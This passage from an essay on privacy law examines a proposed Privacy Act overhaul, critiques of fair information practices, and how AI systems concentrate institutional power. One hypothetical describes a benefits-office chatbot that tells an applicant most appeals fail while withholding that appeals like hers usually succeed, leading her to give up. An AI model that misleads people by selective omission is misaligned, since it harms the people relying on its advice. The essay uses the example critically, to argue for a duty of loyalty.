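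The proposed Privacy Act overhaul would replace uniform rules with rules that depend on risk. Uses such as investigative surveillance and deciding who qualifies for benefits would face stricter rules, while routine office work would face fewer, according to Biometric Update's *US lawmaker unveils plan for sweeping overhaul of Privacy Act*. That could satisfy some of the benefits reformers and fraud experts who, according to GovExec's *Lawmaker pitches blueprint for post-DOGE privacy overhaul* (2026), want agencies to share more data. But agencies could rate their own projects as low risk, just as they have called almost any disclosure compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected.

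The plan would create a new watchdog in Congress, either as a separate office or by expanding the GAO, and the watchdog would absorb the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Trahan's office expected the Supreme Court to let presidents dismiss the heads of independent agencies, so it looked for a place outside the president's control. For risky uses, agencies would automatically send the watchdog system logs of who opened which records and where data went. Its staff could also get read-only accounts and interview officials. If enough affected people asked, it would give an opinion on whether an agency had rated a use correctly. Each large agency would also have a full-time chief privacy officer.

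Automatic logs would be a large improvement on letters that agencies take months to answer. They matter even more if AI agents do the searching, because an AI agent can open a million files overnight without any supervisor noticing. But the logs would be sensitive, because they could reveal whom the FBI was investigating, and a central store of them would attract spies. The plan would have agencies remove classified and privileged material before sending their logs, which is sensible but lets each agency decide what the watchdog sees.

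A more basic objection is that the watchdog could not stop anything. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about the head of GAO, that Congress may not give executive power to an official it can remove. The plan therefore makes the watchdog's opinions nonbinding. A Congress controlled by the president's party might also underfund the watchdog or ignore its findings. The watchdog would work best alongside the plan's court remedies, since a plaintiff could use its findings to show a judge what the agency had done.

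Senators in 1974 thought GAO was poorly suited to oversee privacy because the work would distract it from auditing. That concern looks less serious now because GAO has audited compliance with the Privacy Act since the 1970s and has found many of the failures that OMB missed or tolerated.

Privacy groups, including EPIC, support the plan, and *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3* (Bloch-Wehba, 2026) separately calls for wider coverage and independent oversight. Passing the plan will be harder. Trahan's office calls it bipartisan, but Punchbowl News described it as a program for a future Democratic Congress, in a passage reproduced in *Rep. Trahan releases report on DOGE, Privacy Act* (Stuessy, 2026). The plan is aimed at the Congress that meets in January 2027, and Trump can veto a bill until January 2029. Proposals for a regulator over private companies have done no better. A House bill to create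 a Digital Privacy Agency had no cosponsors in April 2026, according to National Law Review's *Data Privacy Update* (2026). In September, experts interviewed for *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) said Congress would probably not pass any general data privacy law that year.

McClain Delaney's narrower bill has a somewhat better chance, because it would fix the Privacy Act without creating an agency. But all four of its cosponsors are Democrats, whereas the Senate's 1974 privacy bill had a Republican cosponsor, Charles Percy. Republicans may become more interested when a Democratic president inherits the linked databases and the broad routine uses. If Congress can pass only one change before then, it should let courts stop unlawful uses of data under the Privacy Act, because paying people years later doesn't undo what an agency has already learned about them.

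## Whether rules for fair record keeping can limit power

A court can stop an agency only if the agency breaks a rule. The benefits office could follow every rule in the Privacy Act and still know enough about Ana Ruiz to make her afraid to complain. Critics have argued since the 1970s that fair information practices could never prevent this, because the practices govern how institutions handle records, not how much power the records give them.

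The criticism matters for anyone who reasons from the old databanks to AI. That argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Pooled records gave institutions power over the people described in them.
2. Procedural rules, such as notice, access and correction, were meant to check that power.
3. The rules weakened where they depended on institutions restraining themselves.
4. Large AI systems that use personal data create the same kind of power.
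5. AI therefore needs firmer limits, which do not depend on self-restraint.

The first four claims all need some correction, and the corrections affect what kind of limits the fifth can support.

### What pooled records add

Records often help the people in them. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, wrote in his foreword to the department's 1973 report that Medicare would be "impossible to administer without computers." A credit file lets someone borrow from a bank where nobody knows her. The Army's files on protesters, meanwhile, were so poor that its own lawyer called them worthless. One could conclude that power comes from laws, budgets and police, and that files are only a tool.

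Files let an institution choose whom to use its power on, and they tend to serve whoever could afford to build them. The sociologist James Rule, in *The Whole World Is Watching*, points out that American lenders can look up a score for almost any borrower, while car buyers have no comparable system to tell them what a model's owners spend on repairs over five years. Computers could do both jobs, but only the lenders were organized and had money to invest.

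Rule also argues that "political climates change, whereas the powers conferred by such systems endure." For example, SAVE was first used in benefit offices and later to check voter rolls. The first premise holds if it means only that pooled records added to power institutions already had.

### Rule's case against fair procedures

The second premise overstates the aim of the five principles. In *Safeguards for Privacy*, the 1973 committee based its rules on "mutuality." The members reasoned that a record usually serves both the institution and the person, so neither should decide alone what goes into it or who sees it. They admitted that this formula could not determine which facts an institution may record, or why. They also all thought the technology was beneficial and did not want to obstruct it.

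Rule considers this the central defect of the privacy codes that more than 60 countries had adopted by 2011. The codes cover how an institution treats the data it has, but hardly ever address how much surveillance to permit. Rule writes that "bureaucratic needs for personal information are not like the body's needs for oxygen," yet the codes accept the institution's claim to "need" the data.

His example is the tax service. It needs reports of wages and interest, but it would catch more cheats if it also received a live feed of every card purchase and utility payment. A code of fair practice would not prevent this, because the service could announce the feed, let taxpayers inspect it and correct the errors. Those steps would make the feed more accurate and therefore better at catching people. They would probably also make the public more willing to accept it.

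The historian Margaret O'Mara, whom Holt quotes, blames today's technology giants on the reformers of the 1960s and 1970s, who chose "to demand data transparency rather than limit data collection" and left private industry alone. That seems too strong, because the same companies also grew large in Europe, where the law covered private companies.

Defenders of the principles can cite Rule's own concession that "we are normally better off with fair information practices in place." They can add that one of the five principles, the rule against reusing data without consent, limits what an institution can do as well as the procedures it must follow. Congress went further in 1974, when it required agencies to keep only relevant and necessary information and restricted files on political activity.

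Notice can also help people who have no choice about being in a file, because a reporter or a judge may learn of it. The late notices for SAVE helped its opponents win in the district court, though the system is running again. Procedures can expose a growing system and slow it down, but they don't limit how large it can become.

### Relying on the people in the files

Plenty of evidence supports the third premise. American companies could treat the principles as advice except where laws covered their particular industries, and the Association of Research Libraries describes their compliance as largely voluntary. Government agencies decided for themselves which uses were compatible.

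Yet rules that left little to self-restraint also failed when the tax agency gave addresses to immigration officers. Legislators have also weakened protections on purpose. The National Research Council's *Engaging Privacy and Information Technology in a Digital Age* (2007) cites the political scientist Priscilla Regan, who counted seven bills in one decade that explicitly traded privacy for expected gains in efficiency. The best defense of firm rules is that their failures are easier to see, which is why a judge could count the tax agency's violations.

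Another weakness, which the premise leaves out, is that the rules expect people to look after their own records. The law professor Daniel Solove called this "privacy self-management" in a 2013 article and argued that nobody can do it. Too many organizations hold data for anyone to deal with each separately. The harm also often comes from combining facts, so a person can't judge it when she gives up any one of them. Ruiz might reasonably let a pharmacy keep a record of her purchases and a weather app track her location, but she couldn't learn from either form what a third company would work out from both.

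Woodrow Hartzog, another law professor, supports the point with numbers in *Privacy the Dark Side of Control*, an essay for IAI News. Researchers estimated that an ordinary internet user would need 76 working days to read every privacy policy they meet in a year. Phone apps can ask for more than 235 kinds of permission. Hartzog thinks control over one's information is essential, so he objects to companies and lawmakers relying on it so heavily. A user who never finds the right setting appears to have agreed, which shifts the risk from the company to her.

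Cate (2006), in *The Failure of Fair Information Practice Principles*, gives a different account of what went wrong. The early principles combined limits on what institutions could do with rights for individuals. In the 1990s and 2000s, lawmakers reduced the principles largely to notice and choice. A 1999 law made American financial companies explain their data practices to customers, and by July 2001 the companies had mailed about two billion notices, at an estimated cost of $2 billion to $5 billion. Fewer than 5 percent of customers opted out of having their information shared. In a survey of 1,001 people that September, 35 percent could not recall receiving a notice, though the average American had received a dozen or more.

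Cate also describes a 1997 trial in which the phone company U.S. West asked customers for permission to use their call records for marketing. When it asked at the end of calls customers had made, 72 percent agreed. When it phoned people at home, it never managed to ask more than half of them. A company's consent rate may therefore depend more on how it asks than on what people want. Much of this evidence comes from businesses that wanted the data, and Cate was advising a policy center at a corporate law firm when he submitted the chapter to regulators. But Hartzog and Solove, who want stricter regulation than he does, agree that notices have failed.

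Critics of the rules disagree about the remedy. Cate thinks the rules burden business without protecting anyone. He would regulate only harmful uses of data, defining harm as "damage to persons or property." That would exclude Ruiz's fear of attending a protest, much as the Supreme Court excluded humiliation from the damages a person can win under the Privacy Act. Hartzog and Richards (2021), in *The U.S. Urgently Needs a Comprehensive Privacy Law*, object that the rules treat data processing as worthwhile in itself, when "even fairly processed data can lead to oppression and abuse." They argue that asking for consent makes the collection seem normal. Their idea of harm fits surveillance better than Cate's, though courts would find it harder to apply.

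Solove and Hartzog (2024), in *Kafka in the Age of AI and the Futility of Privacy*, go further, arguing that people given control over their data will give it up. They compare the public to Franz Kafka's characters, who submit to authorities without being forced to. Fiction is weak evidence, but they also cite experiments in which people with more control over their information disclosed more of it, and a study in which people blamed themselves when others misused their data.

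People use control when a single decision is enough. Americans have put more than 200 million phone numbers on the federal Do Not Call list, which requires one short form. California's site for deleting data from brokers works the same way. The list still needs enforcement because fraudulent callers ignore it, but its popularity suggests that people ignore privacy notices partly because the notices offer them so little. Solove himself worries that officials who decide on everyone's behalf take away choices that some people would want to make. The third premise should therefore also include the rules' dependence on constant effort by individuals as a reason they fail.

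### Where a model differs from a databank

A databank gives an institution power over people through the records it keeps about them. Some AI systems do this faster, such as a model that searches old files for a caseworker. AI systems differ from databanks in other ways.

A model can infer facts that nobody recorded. Solove stresses in his slides for the Privacy + Security Academy (2026) how surprising such inferences can be. A person who agrees to share her shopping history cannot meaningfully agree to reveal an illness if she doesn't know that the history reveals it. Withholding her own data may not help, because the model can learn the pattern from other people's data. She also cannot ask to see an inference before someone has made it. Lenders and insurers were already using records to predict behavior in the 1970s, but they predicted a few outcomes from a few columns of figures, while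 a language model can guess at almost anything from ordinary text.

AI can also influence people by talking to them. Suppose the benefits office offers applicants a chatbot, and Ruiz asks it whether to appeal a decision. It replies, truthfully, that most appeals fail, but leaves out that appeals like hers usually succeed. She gives up. Her record is accurate and nobody has disclosed it, so none of the five principles applies. In a 2025 experiment with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots could change political opinions, and that tailoring the arguments to each person added little. If that holds more generally, even perfect control over personal data would not prevent most of this influence.

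The benefits differ too, since a databank of taxpayers mainly helps to collect tax, while a model trained on a broad range of writing can help people who appear nowhere in it. In *The Great Scrape*, Solove and Hartzog conclude that scraping, the automated copying of websites that supplies much training data, violates nearly every principle of privacy law. They still reject a complete ban, because search engines, researchers and journalists also scrape, and a ban would hold back useful AI. They would require a legitimate basis for scraping, encourage it in the public interest, and restrict it for harmful or risky uses. Society could lose far more from an outright ban than researchers lost when Congress abandoned the data center.

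Finally, a few suppliers serve many institutions. In 1973 each bank and agency ran its own record system, with its own faults. Suppose three landlords each wrongly reject 5 percent of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three will reject one good applicant in 8,000. If they rent the same model and it makes the same mistakes for each of them, all three will reject one in 20. Real cases will fall in between, since landlords can set up a model differently. Concentration also helps regulators, who can inspect five suppliers more easily than 50,000 landlords. But laws that treat companies and the state separately do not fit a supplier that serves both. Solove (2026) calls government and commercial surveillance "two sides of the same coin."

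The fourth premise is therefore too simple. AI makes the old power of the databank easier to use and adds new powers that the record-keeping rules never addressed.

### The center of 1968 and the scattered files of today

Imagine that Congress had built the National Data Center in 1968 under a strict law. The center holds tax, Social Security and census tapes in one building. An independent commission runs it, and its staff may produce only statistics. The law makes no exception for uses compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected, and anyone who looks up an individual goes to prison. Now imagine a government with no such center. Fifty agencies keep their own files and use different identifiers for the same person. But each agency lets AI agents working for authorized officials read its files, and an agent with enough permissions can read them all together.

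Officials have more power in the second case. At the center, someone who wanted a file on Ruiz would need a programmer, an operator and a lot of time. A fast tape drive of the mid-1960s took a little over four minutes to read a full reel, so ten drives running nonstop would need more than two and a half days to read the 9,000 tapes on Edgar Dunn's list. A better-organized center could have kept an index to shorten the search. One pass could search for thousands of names almost as easily as for one, so the delay would protect individuals more than groups. The tapes would also hold mostly figures. With scattered files, an official could ask in plain English which nurses in the county have complained about the benefits office and owe back taxes, and have a list within minutes.

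The comparison is unfair to today's systems, because a center built in 1968 would have replaced its tapes long ago. With today's computers, its staff could answer the same question just as fast. The center would still be easier to oversee than scattered files, because an inspector would have one building to visit, one set of logs to read and one law to apply, and any search for a named person would be a crime. With scattered files, the tax agency's log would show that an authorized agent opened a tax record, and the benefits office's log would show that the same agent opened a complaint. Each entry could look proper, and nobody would see the combination unless they compared the logs.

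The center's weakness is that Congress could remove all its protections at once, as it did for census answers in March 1942. A president could also replace the people in charge. Scattered files used to offer some protection against this, because many officials had to cooperate and some would refuse, as the Civil Service Commission at first did in 1977. That protection is weaker now that a president can use one executive order to direct every agency head to open the files.

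This doesn't prove that Congress should have built the center, because nobody in 1968 was offering such a strict law. The alternative was scattered files that hardly anyone could read together, and the 1973 committee called assembling dossiers from them "a more difficult technical feat than most laymen realize." Keeping the files separate delayed such dossiers, but Gallagher warned even then that the smaller collections were "still data centers, and they can be linked." Kraus reports that Dunn, who wanted linked data for research, told the Budget Bureau that the problem of access "does not reside in the assembly of records in a center." Dunn was concerned with the capacity to bring records together on request. That capacity now matters more for officials' power than where the files are.

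### Limits that don't depend on consent

The critics propose several kinds of firmer limit, and the simplest is to ban particular uses. Cate would ban uses that are always harmful, and Hartzog and Richards want bans or moratoria on some whole technologies. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI to build face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs. A ban protects people who never read a notice, and a court can usually tell whether someone has broken it. But legislators can ban only what they can describe, and they will miss uses that nobody has thought of, so bans work best for a short list of plainly unacceptable practices.

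Strict data minimization does not require such foresight. According to *Data Minimization's Wolf Problem* (2026), the idea goes back to the principles of the 1970s, and European law made it a firm requirement. Minimization is the most direct answer to Rule's worry about changing governments, because future officials cannot misuse data that was never kept. MacCarthy (2010) takes the opposing view that the law should regulate how data is used rather than radically curtail its collection. Cate agrees, because the same data may serve both good and bad ends.

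How strictly a rule limits personal data should depend on the kind of data. An agency can list what it needs to decide a claim and delete the rest on a schedule. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list its needs in this way, and a strict rule could leave it with too little text to train on in some languages. The developer can still leave out phone numbers and medical records, which teach the model little about language and expose people to the most harm.

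A duty of loyalty would require a company to act in the interests of the people who trust it with their information, as doctors and lawyers must. "Your doctor has a fiduciary duty to you. ChatGPT doesn't," says the law professor Nita Farahany. Solove quotes her on his blog, TeachPrivacy (2026), and argues that AI companies should owe such duties now that chatbots analyze medical records and give personal advice. Of these proposals, only this one directly addresses influence through conversation. Under such a duty, Ruiz's chatbot would have to tell her that appeals like hers usually succeed.

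Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company cannot be loyal to its users if it makes money by exploiting them and its directors answer to shareholders. A legislature could put the duty to users first, but courts would have to work out what that means for a free service funded by advertising. Loyalty also requires a relationship, and a data broker has none with Ruiz. The benefits office has to protect public money as well as help her.

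Rule would give people a property right over commercial use of their data, so that no company could sell it without express permission. Solove and Hartzog predict that "companies will entice them to trade those rights for trinkets." Rule's default of no sale would protect people who do nothing, and he would not let anyone sign the right away permanently. But his proposal would still bring back the endless requests for permission that make self-management fail. *Protecting Privacy in an AI Era* (Schneier 2026) summarizes a July 2026 essay in which Solove prefers to treat companies more like makers of food and drugs, with liability for careless design and for algorithms that cause harm. Liability works best for harms that a victim can discover and prove, so it does little about a secret profile.

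The remaining option is to limit who may hold several capabilities at once. The government could keep its tax, health and police files, and its agencies could use AI, but no official's AI agent could search across those files to investigate a person, or to pick people out by their traits, without specific authority from a statute or a judge. A separate body would grant the permissions and keep a joint log of searches that cross from one agency to another. The same principle could stop a company that runs AI agents for government agencies from also selling those agencies personal data. GW Law's *Protecting Privacy to Combat Authoritarianism* describes Solove's proposals, which include restrictions on what companies may sell or provide to the government. Suppliers' contract terms cannot secure these limits, because an agency can change suppliers.

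This would give scattered files some of the imaginary center's advantages in oversight without putting all the records in one place. The joint log should record which files an agent opened and under what authority, but not what the files contained. Under the limit, an investigator who must wait for permission will miss some fraud, and a child protection worker may not see a warning in another agency's file in time. Legislators cannot prevent all such failures, but they can reduce them by authorizing particular combinations of records in advance, as Congress did when it let the Treasury check payments against the list of deaths. Rule writes that "there will be tragedies" under serious limits, and he accepts that some criminals would escape and some tax cheats would go undetected.
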